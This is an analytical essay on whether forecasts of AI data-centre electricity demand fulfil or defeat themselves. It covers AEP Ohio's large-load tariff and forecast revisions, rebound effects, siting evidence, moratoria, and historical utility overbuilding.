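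Data centres have far fewer owners than roads have drivers. Quartz (2026) reports that five data centres of 1 GW or more were due to open in 2026, each run by a different company. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, estimate that six companies' data centres used about 118 TWh worldwide in 2024. A new power line could therefore go unused if one of these companies changed its plans, whereas a single driver has almost no effect on how much a road is used.

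Developers can also choose between states, whereas most drivers need roads near their homes. Even after data centres open, their owners can move some of the computing from one to another. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) finds that this saves money only when the difference in electricity prices is large and occurs at hours when the work can move. Owners also need spare equipment at the cheaper site and have to meet their customers' deadlines. Under these conditions, a fall in electricity prices at one site can raise load there and lower it elsewhere.

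### Cheap power or early power?

New capacity could attract developers by making electricity cheaper or by making it available sooner. How much a lower price matters depends on how much of a data centre's total cost is electricity. A site with a peak load of 1 GW and a load factor of 80% uses about 7 TWh a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs

7 million MWh × $60 = $420 million a year.

Chips and buildings cost far more than electricity. According to *The finances of AI*, a web page from the research organisation Epoch AI, a typical 1 GW AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI puts the total at $8.5 billion a year after spreading the up-front cost over the life of the equipment and adding the cost of financing. About $7.6 billion of that is for chips, buildings and other capital, 18 times the electricity bill in the example. The total would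 be about $13 billion a year if the owner replaced the chips after three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

Epoch AI's data centre differs slightly from the one in the example. Its 1 GW covers only the computing equipment, not the cooling, but the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, so the site also uses about 7 TWh a year. Epoch AI assumes electricity costs $83 per megawatt-hour, which makes it about 7% of the total cost. At $60 per megawatt-hour, it would be 5%.

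If spare capacity cut the price of electricity from $60 to $45, the developer would save $105 million a year, a little over 1% of its costs. A one-month delay after the chips had arrived would waste about $630 million in capital costs, which is more than the site spends on electricity in a year.

A developer can avoid much of that waste by ordering the chips later, but a delay still postpones its profit. Suppose the site earns 20% more than it costs, or about $1.7 billion a year. A three-month delay then postpones about $420 million of profit, as much as the site's electricity bill for a year. If opening a year early brought in an extra $1.7 billion, the developer could pay nearly $50 more per megawatt-hour for the first five years and be no worse off than if it had opened on schedule. A developer with no customers lined up would value an early opening much less. These figures are illustrative,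 and there seem to be no published measurements of what developers pay to open sooner.

Companies act as if time matters more than price. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. According to Quartz, xAI aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to 1 GW in 12 months. Developers' purchases of their own gas turbines are also consistent with putting speed ahead of price.

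Crosier and colleagues assume in their model of the Texas market that data centres respond less to price than other customers do. Even so, their formula implies that doubling the wholesale price from $30 to $60 would cut data centres' demand for electricity by 44%. In the example above, that doubling would raise the site's total cost by less than 3%. So small an increase seems unlikely to cut demand nearly in half, so the model probably still makes data centres too sensitive to price.

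Price can matter more when two utilities offer power on the same date. A saving of $105 million a year comes to $2.1 billion over 20 years, which might persuade a developer to choose Georgia over Ohio without affecting whether it builds. Tax breaks can be worth more than a year of that saving. A 6% sales tax on $20 billion of servers would cost $1.2 billion, nearly as much as three years of electricity. Epoch AI leaves sales tax out of its estimate because most states exempt data-centre equipment.

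### Cheaper computing and the rebound effect

Electricity use can also grow because computers become more efficient. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this extra use a rebound effect when it cancels part of the saving from greater efficiency, and the Jevons paradox when it exceeds the saving. In AI, the rebound comes from better chips and software, so it would add to demand even if no utility built capacity in response to a forecast. It therefore belongs in D₀, the demand that exists regardless of forecasts, rather than in the capacity effect.

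Whether total energy use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing, ε. If the price and the energy needed for a unit of computing both fall by half, total energy use changes by a factor of

2^(ε − 1).

Energy use rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites two estimates of ε for cloud computing, one from the early years of Amazon's service and one from a market with both fixed and fluctuating prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer estimate for AI models.

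| What researchers measured | Elasticity | Energy use after a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 | 15% higher |
| Cloud computing at fixed and fluctuating prices | About 0.5 | 29% lower |
| Open-source AI models, between sellers (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | 8% higher |

The estimate for AI models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to them. Several companies there sell the same open-source model at different prices. A company that cut its price by 10% sold about 11% more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But it took some of those sales from rivals offering the same model, and OpenRouter's software often steers requests to cheaper sellers, so demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably does not hold in the short run, but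 they leave open whether it holds in the long run because companies take time to adopt AI.

Over two years, the price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000. But the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, because many switched to better models. A customer who spends the savings on a larger model may use as much energy as before.

Other recent papers predict a stronger rebound but provide less evidence for it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) asserts that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold. It also points out that some causes of falling prices save no energy, in which case any extra use raises electricity demand. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that developers will use efficiency gains to let models reason for longer and to serve more people. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta's finding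 that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because the gains led to new uses. One company's experience can't show how much of the growth would have happened anyway. Greater use also doesn't always require more energy. *Our new article published today in Joule* (Koomey, 2021) makes this point about internet traffic, where energy use also depends on how quickly efficiency improves.

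The same elasticities give a rough idea of how much demand cheaper electricity could create. If electricity is 5% of the cost of computing, a 10% cut in its price lowers that cost by 0.5%. With an elasticity of 1.11, customers use about 0.6% more computing. That is equivalent to about 0.3 GW of the 47 GW of data-centre capacity the US had at the end of 2025. Even with an elasticity of 3, the increase would be only 0.7 GW. If new power plants create much demand for AI, they probably do so by supplying power sooner, and some of that demand would have arrived later anyway.

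### Does spare power attract data centres?

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) comes closest to testing whether new capacity creates new demand. It compares the floor area of data centres with additions of power plants in US counties from 2010 to 2024, and finds no significant rise in generating capacity in the five years before a county's first data centre. If new plants attracted data centres, capacity should have risen in those years.

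This is weak evidence against an effect, because a data centre can use power from plants in other counties. Developers may also look for spare capacity at an old plant or substation, which would not appear in data on new plants. Most of the period studied also predates today's gigawatt campuses.

Ma mainly argues that data centres lead to new power plants. The estimated increase is largest three years after a county's first data centre opens, but its confidence interval includes zero. Ma also says that a test with a one-year lag effectively rules out abundant power as the main reason for choosing a site. One year is too short to rule this out, because developers and utilities plan much further ahead, and Ma acknowledges that the test can't fully exclude developers choosing sites where they expect new power.

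Chen and colleagues used language models to analyse company reports, policy documents and news coverage from 2015 to 2025. They found that older data centres tended to be near their users, while new AI sites cluster in places with plentiful energy, good networks and favourable policies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that companies are planning gigawatt sites in states such as Texas because natural gas is abundant there and regulation is lighter. These findings suggest that power now matters more in choosing a site, although company statements and news stories may not give companies' real reasons.

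Power also has to be available where the data centres are. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) simulated adding 5 GW of data centres at each of six places in Texas without new power plants, storage or transmission lines. Unserved demand varied nearly a thousandfold, from very little around Houston and Austin to a great deal at Childress in the north. With all three added, the grid could serve the load at all six places. A new line could therefore bring data centres to Childress that would otherwise have gone to Houston, without changing the total for Texas.

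Low prices may attract data centres too. EPRI, a research institute that utilities help fund, warns in *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) that this can mislead researchers, because data centres that choose areas with cheap electricity will seem to have lowered prices there. After allowing for this, EPRI found that a doubling of data-centre capacity reduced household electricity prices by roughly 4% between 2015 and 2024. Ma cites other research that found higher prices. If EPRI is right, a utility that fills its spare capacity could lower its prices and attract more customers. This feedback loop would probably be weak, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs.

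Most of the evidence on discounts comes from other industries. In 2018 the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of state and local incentives for US businesses and estimated that between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them would have decided differently without the money. Data centres may respond more strongly because they depend less on local workers and customers, but Bartik's estimates are a reason to doubt a utility that claims its discounts won every new contract.

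There is even less direct evidence that faster connections create new demand. Customers soon claimed all the capacity that Georgia Power won approval for, but nobody outside the negotiations knows how many of them would otherwise have gone to other states.

### Does the national total rise?

No published study appears to estimate how much US data-centre load exists only because utilities built more capacity. Comparing counties or states is not enough to estimate this, because data centres that new capacity attracts to one place might otherwise have been built in another.

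The effect depends partly on whether chips or power are scarcer. Suppose chipmakers can supply enough chips for 15 GW of new US data centres next year, and utilities can power all 15 GW. Another gigawatt of power in Georgia would only draw chips away from another state. If utilities could power only 12 GW, the extra gigawatt would let developers use chips that would otherwise sit in storage or go abroad. In 2026, buyers faced shortages of both chips and power. BloombergNEF's chip-based scenario for 2030 is well above its base case, which suggests that power and construction will be the tighter limits by then if chip sales grow as expected.

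Data centres that cannot find power in the US might open in other countries, in which case new American capacity would raise US load without raising the world's. But other countries can take only a limited number. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the UK's. BloombergNEF expects the US to add more than 60 GW by 2030, so in a serious American shortage many projects would probably have to wait.

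While power is short, new capacity probably raises national load, mainly by connecting customers who are already waiting and letting others open sooner. The evidence that it creates demand that would not otherwise exist is much weaker. Cheaper electricity seems able to create only a little such demand, and nobody has measured how many projects exist only because power was available early.

Researchers could adapt Duranton and Turner's method to study this further. Factories and coal plants that closed for reasons unrelated to AI have left behind grid connections, much as old railways left routes for highways. If data centres opened near these connections more often than in otherwise similar places, that would be good evidence that spare capacity attracts them. To learn whether it also adds to the national total, researchers would have to follow the developers who did not get power. Texas's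 pause on new connections gives them a chance to record which projects wait, which move to another state and which are abandoned. The 17 projects that were ready to connect are unlikely to move because they are already built, so projects whose developers are still choosing a site would be more informative.

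## How high forecasts are cut back or defeated

In 2023 AEP Ohio, which delivers electricity to Columbus and much of the rest of the state, stopped agreeing to connect new data centres in central Ohio because its grid lacked the capacity to serve them. Requests kept coming, and Tomich (2026) reports in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that 50 customers were asking for 30 GW by the summer of 2025, about three times the highest load AEP Ohio had ever served. The utility then introduced stricter terms for data centres, and by February 2026 developers had signed contracts for only 5.6 GW.

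Elsewhere, data centres have faced higher bills, local protests and limits on connections. A forecast can defeat itself by provoking reactions like these. But some of them only correct the forecast without reducing demand, and others would have happened regardless of the forecast.

### The terms of a large-load tariff

A large-load tariff sets prices and conditions for very big customers. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved one for AEP Ohio and told the utility to resume connections. The commission adopted the stricter of two rival settlements, which was backed by AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate (PUCO, 2025). Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the energy group of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association backed the other.

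AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centres above 25 MW. Its main terms are:

- Study fee: the developer must control a site and pay $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the size of the project, before AEP Ohio works out how to serve it.
- Construction costs: a developer that cancels before the connection is ready, or delays by more than 12 months, repays everything AEP Ohio has spent on building it.
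- Collateral: the developer puts up cash or a guarantee worth half of its minimum charges over the whole contract, unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash.
- Contract length: the developer has up to four years to reach its full load, and the contract runs for eight years after that.
- Minimum bill: a large customer pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less.
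- Exit fee: after five years at full load, the customer can leave by paying three years of minimum charges.

A customer that leaves after five of the eight years saves almost nothing, because the exit fee equals the minimum charges for the remaining three. A customer that needs less power can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to 25% of its capacity to another data centre, but otherwise it is committed for up to 12 years.

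The study fee is small, at 33 cents per kilowatt for a 300 MW project. The collateral and the minimum bill cost far more.

### What a developer owes for power it does not use

Suppose a developer contracts for 300 MW and uses only 150 MW, about the proportion that ERCOT found in Texas. Assume a delivery charge of $8 a month per kilowatt. This is a round figure, close to one of the distribution charges in the tariff book that AEP Ohio (2026) publishes, and a site this large would probably pay mainly for transmission instead. The developer owes:

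85% × 300,000 kW × $8 = $2.04 million a month.

The data centre would owe $1.2 million a month if it paid only for what it used. The minimum charge adds $840,000 a month, or about $10 million a year. Data centres that signed before the tariff took effect have a minimum of 60% of contracted capacity, which would make the bill $1.44 million a month. A new data centre that never opens normally pays for its full contracted capacity, or $2.4 million a month.

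If the developer takes four years to reach full load on the slowest schedule the tariff allows, its minimum charges over 12 years total about $266 million. It would have to post half of that, $133 million, as collateral when it signed.

These payments cover delivery. Large customers in Ohio can buy the electricity itself from competing suppliers, and the minimum does not require them to buy any. The tariff therefore protects other customers from much of the cost of unused lines, but not from the cost of generating capacity that PJM buys because a forecast was too high.

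### Where the 30 GW went

The various figures for AEP Ohio's data centres count different things. Most of the figures below come from a letter AEP Ohio sent to the commission in February 2026, described in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

| What the figure counts | Load |
|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff, without contracts | More than 30 GW |
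| Requests whose developers paid for a study (36 sites) | 13.0 GW |
| New contracts signed under the tariff | 5.6 GW |
| Contracts signed before the tariff | 12.2 GW |
| All contracts, old and new | 17.9 GW |

The new contracts cover 19% of the load that developers had requested, excluding the 12.2 GW for which customers had already signed. If that load is counted both before and after, the total fell by 58%, from about 42 GW to 18 GW.

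The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay for the grid through their bills, says the reduction means little. Its president said in a statement that AEP Ohio had used the 30 GW figure in the media but never for planning, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The association's *Speculative Forecasts Drive Real Costs as Grid Expansion Accelerates* (2026) adds that the utility has since called the figure "purely speculative". AEP Ohio did include part of the queue in its forecast, though never the full 30 GW.

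### Why the forecast for 2030 fell

RMI credits new tariffs with cutting forecast demand in 2030 by about a third at AEP Ohio and by about half at Indiana Michigan Power, which has the same parent company, American Electric Power (AEP). The figures match the amounts of new large load that AEP asked PJM to add to its forecast in October 2024 and September 2025:

| Large load added to summer peak (MW) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
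|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio, October 2024 | 3,423 | 3,969 | 4,443 | 11,421 |
| AEP Ohio, September 2025 | 3,526 | 4,724 | 6,338 | 7,615 |
| Indiana Michigan Power, October 2024 | 2,076 | 2,565 | 3,265 | 6,045 |
| Indiana Michigan Power, September 2025 | 1,761 | 2,224 | 2,526 | 3,192 |

AEP Ohio's forecast fell for 2030 but rose for each of the three years before it, because AEP counted projects differently from 2030 on (*2024 Load Forecast Adjustments*, 2024). For the years up to 2029, it counted only projects with signed agreements. From 2030 it also counted projects without them if the developer controlled the land and the local grid was full. In Ohio these additional projects came to 11.2 GW, which AEP multiplied by 60%, the minimum bill then in force, to get 6.7 GW.

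A year later, AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) moved Ohio's unsigned load to 2031–2035. Most of the "one-third" cut came from this delay. Without the 6.7 GW of unsigned load, the earlier forecast for 2030 would have been about 4.7 GW, so the load backed by agreements had grown. The new forecast still rose to 22.3 GW by 2036, including 11.1 GW that remained unsigned.

AEP counted unsigned load because it could not sign customers without more transmission capacity and could not add capacity without signed customers. Including the unsigned load in the forecast would end what AEP called a "circular reference", because PJM could then plan the lines and AEP could sign the customers. This would make the forecast more accurate, as AEP thought, but partly because the lines built for the forecast would allow the predicted load to connect.

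The tariff also raised part of the forecast. AEP took the 13.0 GW of projects whose developers had paid for studies and multiplied it by the new minimum bill of 85%, which gave the 11.1 GW. The old minimum of 60% would have given 7.8 GW. The manufacturers' association says the tariff inflated the forecast by at least 3.3 GW, Utility Dive reports. The objection is sound, because a minimum bill sets the least a customer pays, not how much power it draws. If all these data centres opened but drew half of what they requested, as in Texas, they would add 6.5 GW.

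The tariff affected the forecast most clearly in February 2026, when AEP Ohio said it would use signed contracts for transmission planning. Replacing the 11.1 GW of unsigned load with the 5.6 GW of new contracts would lower the eventual total by a quarter, from 22.3 GW to about 17 GW. But *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the utility still expects demand to nearly triple within a decade, and that in March the commission's staff found some double-counting in its figures. AEP Ohio separately cut its rate-setting forecasts for several classes of business customer by up to 33%, the manufacturers' association announced in *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge* (2026).

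The reduction in contracted load did not last long either. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that AEP's contracts across all its states rose 22% to 84 GW in October, mainly because of one 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio. That project is nearly twice the size of all the contracts that survived AEP Ohio's first round of screening combined.

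AEP cut Indiana Michigan Power's forecast for every year, and the new total never rises above 3.5 GW. As in Ohio, the 2024 forecast had jumped in 2030, probably because AEP began counting unsigned load that year. This time AEP dropped most of that load instead of moving it to the 2030s.

In the meantime, Indiana's regulators had approved a tariff for customers of 70 MW or more, or 150 MW across several sites. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all joined the settlement, according to Power Technology. RMI notes that customers need the regulators' approval to reduce their contracted capacity. The tariff may well have discouraged weak projects, but AEP also changed how it counted projects, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

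The remaining load is still 66% of Indiana Michigan Power's record peak. In January 2026 the regulators approved the utility's plan to add generation for this load, as Burke (2026) reports in *State Regulators Approve Indiana Michigan Power Plan to Meet Surging Demand*.

### Were the missing projects ever real?

More than 24 GW of requests in Ohio did not become contracts. The projects behind those requests may never have been serious, may have moved to another state, or may have been real but become unattractive under the new terms.

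About 17 GW dropped out at the first step, which required developers only to show control of a site and pay at most $100,000. A serious developer could do both, so most of this load was probably speculative or duplicated. Utilities had not expected all the requested load to be built. In a 2024 survey by the research institute EPRI, ten utilities had data-centre requests equal to at least half their peak load, but none expected data centres to exceed 35% of its peak within five years, according to Utility Dive. A former Google engineering director told the same publication that even Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times more projects than they are likely to need.

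It is harder to explain why the developers of the other 7.4 GW paid for studies but declined to sign once they saw the financial terms and the plan for serving them. Some may have lacked the money. In the 300 MW example, the minimum charges of about $24 million a year are roughly 1% of the cost of owning and running the data centre, based on Epoch AI's estimates. That would hardly put off a developer with finance and customers, but the $133 million of collateral could stop one without them. The wait may have mattered as much as the cost, because AEP did not expect to start connecting the unsigned load until 2031.

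The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff risks driving data centres to other states. AEP's contracts are at least consistent with this. Its contracted load in Texas rose from 13 GW to about 36 GW between October 2025 and February 2026, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast*. It is probably a coincidence that this 23 GW increase is close to the drop in Ohio. Nobody has matched the projects in the two states, and Texas was attracting developers from all over the country.

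Moving to avoid such terms is also becoming harder. Utility Dive reports that by early 2026 regulators had approved large-load tariffs for AEP's utilities in Ohio, Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia, and AEP had proposed them in Michigan, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. The 10.4 GW contract signed later in Ohio suggests that well-financed developers are still willing to build there. The Ohio tariff seems to have reduced the queue much more than it reduced future demand.

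### When a forecast becomes a contract

A tariff also requires developers that stay and sign contracts to pay for most of the load they predicted, much like an AI company with a take-or-pay contract for compute. AEP Ohio includes that load in its PJM forecast, and PJM plans the lines to serve it. The forecast is then based on signed contracts, whereas in 2024 AEP had hoped that a forecast would lead to contracts.

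This makes the forecast more reliable but no less self-fulfilling. A developer that must pay 85% of its delivery charges regardless of use has a reason to fill the site, perhaps by renting space to another company. If it gives up some capacity, AEP Ohio can reassign it to another data centre. Either way, the lines are more likely to carry the load the utility built them for. The incentive is limited, because delivery is a small part of a data centre's costs and the developer still has to buy the electricity.

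The contract guarantees the utility revenue but doesn't require the data centre to use the power. In the example, AEP Ohio receives 85% of the delivery charges while the data centre uses 50% of the power. The utility's financial forecast is nearly right, although its load forecast was double the actual load. NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, recommends using tariff terms to improve load forecasts and updating the forecasts with data on which projects open. AEP used the 85% minimum as an estimate of load, which shows why the updates are needed.

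### Higher bills and the politics of forecasts

Tariffs mainly remove projects from forecasts. Other reactions can reduce demand itself, but they count towards the counter-effect (c in the small model) only if the forecast provokes them. Neighbours who object to a data centre's noise would object even if nobody had published a forecast, so their opposition lowers D₀, the demand that exists regardless of the forecast.

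Higher electricity bills are the clearest example of a reaction to forecasts. In the PJM capacity auctions, forecast demand from data centres that have not been built has already raised prices. Data centres respond little to electricity prices, so higher bills are likely to affect them mainly through politics.

In Pennsylvania, the utility PPL forecast rapid growth in data centres, and its chief executive said that the near-term risk of building too many power plants "simply does not exist". According to Fortune (2025), PPL's projections helped prompt a state legislator, Danilo Burgos, to propose that regulators inspect how utilities make their forecasts. Customers in Burgos's Philadelphia district had just received higher bills, which their own utility blamed on wholesale prices. Pennsylvania enacted a law on forecasts in November 2025. PPL's forecast thus helped bring about a check on utility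 forecasts, which may reduce what utilities build but does not stop anyone from opening a data centre.

Large customers can also lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of the grid. Indiana Michigan Power has proposed cutting its Indiana rates by $59 million in 2027, partly because of revenue from data centres, according to T&D World's *Indiana Michigan Power Proposes $59 Million Base Rate Reduction for 2027*. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would save about $100 a year. The utility expects regulators to decide in June 2027. If such savings become common, people will have less reason to oppose data centres over their bills.

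### Local opposition and New York's moratorium

People who live near proposed data centres mostly object to the noise, the use of land and water, and the small number of permanent jobs, rather than to load forecasts. In Janesville, Wisconsin, city officials rejected a plan for a data centre at a former General Motors factory site after residents raised concerns, Inside Climate News reports. Voters there and elsewhere in the state have also elected opponents of data centres.

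A project that fails in one town may reappear in another. The developer Tract dropped a plan for 30 buildings near Phoenix in 2024 amid local opposition, according to Utility Dive, but it also proposed three 500 MW campuses in Minnesota. Cancelling the Phoenix project reduced expected load in Arizona but may not have reduced the national total.

Statewide limits are harder to avoid. In July 2026 New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium on data-centre development. It is unclear how much forecasts contributed. EPRI lists earlier New York proposals for surcharges and flexible electricity use, which suggest that expected strain on the grid was one concern, alongside the effects of the sites themselves. Developers can still build in neighbouring states, so the moratorium will probably reduce electricity demand more in New York than in the country as a whole. If other states copy it,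 the national effect will grow.

BloombergNEF raised its national forecast to 194 GW about a week after New York's moratorium. Its analysts had presumably done most of the work before then, so the increase does not show that they thought the moratorium was unimportant.

### Ireland's limits around Dublin

Ireland has limited new data centre connections for longer. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, according to its Central Statistics Office. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a data centre applying for a connection was in a congested area, could generate its own power, and could reduce its use when supplies were short. In practice the grid operator, EirGrid, stopped offering new connections around Dublin and expected the restriction to last until about 2028.

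The regulator acted because data centres were already straining Dublin's grid and because EirGrid was forecasting national shortages that would get worse if it connected every project that had applied. The forecast was therefore partly self-defeating, since it helped prompt action to prevent the shortages.

Load still grew because sites that already had connections kept adding servers. By 2024, data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity. A limit on new connections can take years to affect load if developers hold contracts for capacity they have not yet used. AEP Ohio had signed 12.2 GW of such contracts before its tariff began, so a similar limit there would also have allowed much of the growth.

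Ireland had been restricting data centres, but in December 2025 its regulator adopted a policy that lets them connect if they provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand.

### Federal rules could speed up connections

Some reactions to high forecasts are meant to increase demand. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers above 20 MW to the transmission system. His proposed deposits, readiness tests, withdrawal penalties and full payment for grid upgrades would discourage speculative requests, as a large-load tariff does. But he also proposed faster studies for data centres that would cut their electricity use when asked or had their own generation.

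Wright's proposal responded to expected growth and long waits for connections. If such rules work, they should reduce requests and increase the number of data centres that open. According to EPRI, FERC has also approved a plan by SPP, the grid operator for much of the central US, to connect what it calls high-impact large loads. The plan offers a study of about 90 days to large customers that have generation to support them.

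### Growing without the forecast grid

Grid load can also fall short of utilities' forecasts even when data centres grow as fast as expected, partly because sites with their own turbines draw less power from the grid. An environmental group alleged in a lawsuit, reported by Utility Dive, that Elon Musk's company xAI had 35 gas turbines at its Memphis site in 2025. In April 2025, the turbine maker GE Vernova said data centres accounted for about a third of its 21 GW of reservations.

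Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a data centre that generates some of its own power can contract for less from the grid. A 300 MW data centre with 100 MW of its own turbines can contract for 200 MW, which lowers its minimum from 255 MW to 170 MW. It must install equipment that instantly cuts its load by 100 MW if the turbines fail, so that it never draws more than 200 MW from the grid. The utility can build smaller lines, and the data centre does the same amount of computing as long as its turbines run.

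Another route is to stay on the grid but use less at peak times. Google has proposed an agreement with Indiana Michigan Power that would let the utility call for any number of reductions, each lasting up to 12 hours in summer and 15 in winter. According to EPRI, Google could run its own generators during these periods if they met PJM's rules. OpenAI's contract in Georgia includes a similar promise for 1 GW.

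Such agreements can cut peak demand substantially with little effect on annual energy. Suppose a 300 MW data centre reduces its load by 100 MW for 50 hours a year:

100 MW × 50 hours = 5,000 MWh.

At a load factor of 80%, the site uses about 2.1 million MWh a year, so the reduction is 0.2% of its annual use. If the utility can rely on the reduction, it needs a third less capacity to serve the site at the peak. Much of the generating capacity in a high forecast would then be unnecessary even if every data centre opened.

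High forecasts encourage both arrangements, because developers who expect a long wait for a grid connection look for ways around it. An actual shortage may also be the cause, and it would have the same effect without any forecast. In either case, the arrangements reduce grid load or peak load much more than they reduce computing, so a forecast of AI's growth could come true while the load forecast based on it proved too high.

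### Cancellations and delays

BloombergNEF thinks opposition has been a minor factor so far. Its analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha said in July that developers had cancelled 20 data centres in 2026, while far more were going ahead, according to Inside Climate News. RMI cites a study by the research firm Sightline Climate that tracked 777 projects totalling 190 GW. Twenty cancellations would be less than 3% of those projects, though the two firms may count projects differently.

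Delays are far more common than cancellations. Sightline estimated that up to half of the data centres due in 2026 might not open that year, and JP Morgan found that builders had not started on most of the capacity planned for 2027. These findings do not contradict BloombergNEF, because they concern delays rather than cancellations. They also do not show how much opposition matters, since shortages of equipment and grid connections cause delays too.

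The count of cancellations probably understates the effect of opposition. It leaves out projects that developers shrank to win approval or never announced because they expected a fight. It also doesn't account for the size of the projects. Most of the capacity that BloombergNEF expects by 2035 is still at an early stage, when a town or state can stop a project before the developer has spent much on construction.

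A developer that loses its site is delayed even if it finds another, because preparing a site takes several years. If the loss comes late in that preparation and no second site is ready, the developer may have to repeat much of the work, so a project meant for 2029 could easily slip into the 2030s.

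## What happened after earlier forecasts of rising demand

Nobody will know until the 2030s how today's forecasts turn out. But utilities and investors have built for fast growth several times before, and in those cases we know what they forecast, what they built, how much demand followed and who paid.

### US utilities before 1973

For about two decades after the Second World War, planners could forecast electricity demand by extending the past trend. US use grew by around 7% a year, enough to double every ten years, and utilities ordered plants on the assumption that this growth would continue. A United Nations forecast from the 1950s that assumed slightly more than 7% annual growth was also close, coming within 7% of world demand in 1975, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021).

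Building power plants helped keep demand growing. Hirsh's *Fifteen years later* (2013) explains that larger plants produced cheaper power, which encouraged households to buy appliances and factories to install motors. The extra sales then justified even larger plants. The economist Laurits Christensen and a co-author found that in 1955 nearly every US power company could still lower its unit costs by growing. Utilities also promoted electricity use directly. Time's *Edge of Darkness* describes companies that urged customers to buy more appliances and then pleaded that they had to build more plants to meet demand.

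Politicians treated the forecasts as targets. When a federal survey predicted that electricity needs would double or triple by 1980, President Johnson's *Letter to the Chairman, Federal Power Commission* (1964) called this a challenge that "can and must be met". Doubling in 16 years takes growth of 4.4% a year and tripling takes 7.1%, so meeting the target could mean very different amounts of construction.

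These forecasts were probably self-fulfilling in part. If utilities had expected 4% growth, they would have ordered fewer and smaller plants, prices would have fallen more slowly, and customers would have used less. But Americans were getting richer and buying air conditioners, which would have raised demand whatever utilities forecast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Last Great Electrical Buildout and Our Future* notes that some regions had brownouts because air conditioning spread faster than planners expected. Customers there wanted more power than utilities had built for, so new capacity did not create their demand.

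The foundation, a think tank, presents the 1950s as a model for serving data centres. That model depended on larger plants being cheaper per unit of power, an engineering advantage that forecasts could not extend. Christensen found that by 1970 the bulk of US electricity came from companies that had already used up most of these savings. Fuel prices then jumped in 1973, utilities raised their own prices, and customers cut back. Electricity use fell in 1974 and 1982. It grew by only about 2% a year from 1973 to 2012, according to Hirsh.

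Forecasters took about a decade to adjust to slower growth in demand. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, charted the ten-year growth forecasts that utilities reported to the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). The forecast rate fell from 5.7% in 1977 to 4.0% in 1980 and 2.8% in 1983. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) found that NERC's projections from 1974 onwards had been too high and that the projected growth rate fell every year. Another review, *NERC summary load forecasts*, attributes the overestimates to a slower economy and to utilities that either did not expect high prices to last or underestimated how customers would respond to them.

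Meanwhile, utilities kept finishing plants they had ordered for the old forecasts. According to Hemphill (1984), US generating capacity exceeded peak demand by 57% in 1982, compared with the usual target of 20%. That was enough to serve a peak 31% higher with the usual reserves. Where regulators let utilities charge for surplus plants, the postwar process reversed. Each unit of electricity sold had to cover more of the cost of plants, so prices rose and customers had another reason to use less.

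### Washington State's five reactors

The most expensive mistake of this period was in the Pacific Northwest, where demand had also grown by 7% a year for two decades. In October 1968 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from dams on the Columbia River, announced a plan with its utility customers to build 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and more dams by 1990. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency set up by local public utilities, started building five of the reactors.

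A history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, describes how the forecasts went round in a circle:

1. Bonneville forecast demand for many small utilities that had no forecasters of their own.
2. These utilities sent the forecasts to a regional committee.
3. The committee added them to other utilities' forecasts and reported the total to Bonneville.

In June 1976 Bonneville formally notified the utilities that it might be unable to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. The next month, 88 utilities signed take-or-pay contracts for the fourth and fifth reactors, which obliged them to pay even if the agency never finished the plants. By then the committee expected growth of 4.9% a year, so the earlier 7% forecast explains the original programme better than these last two reactors.

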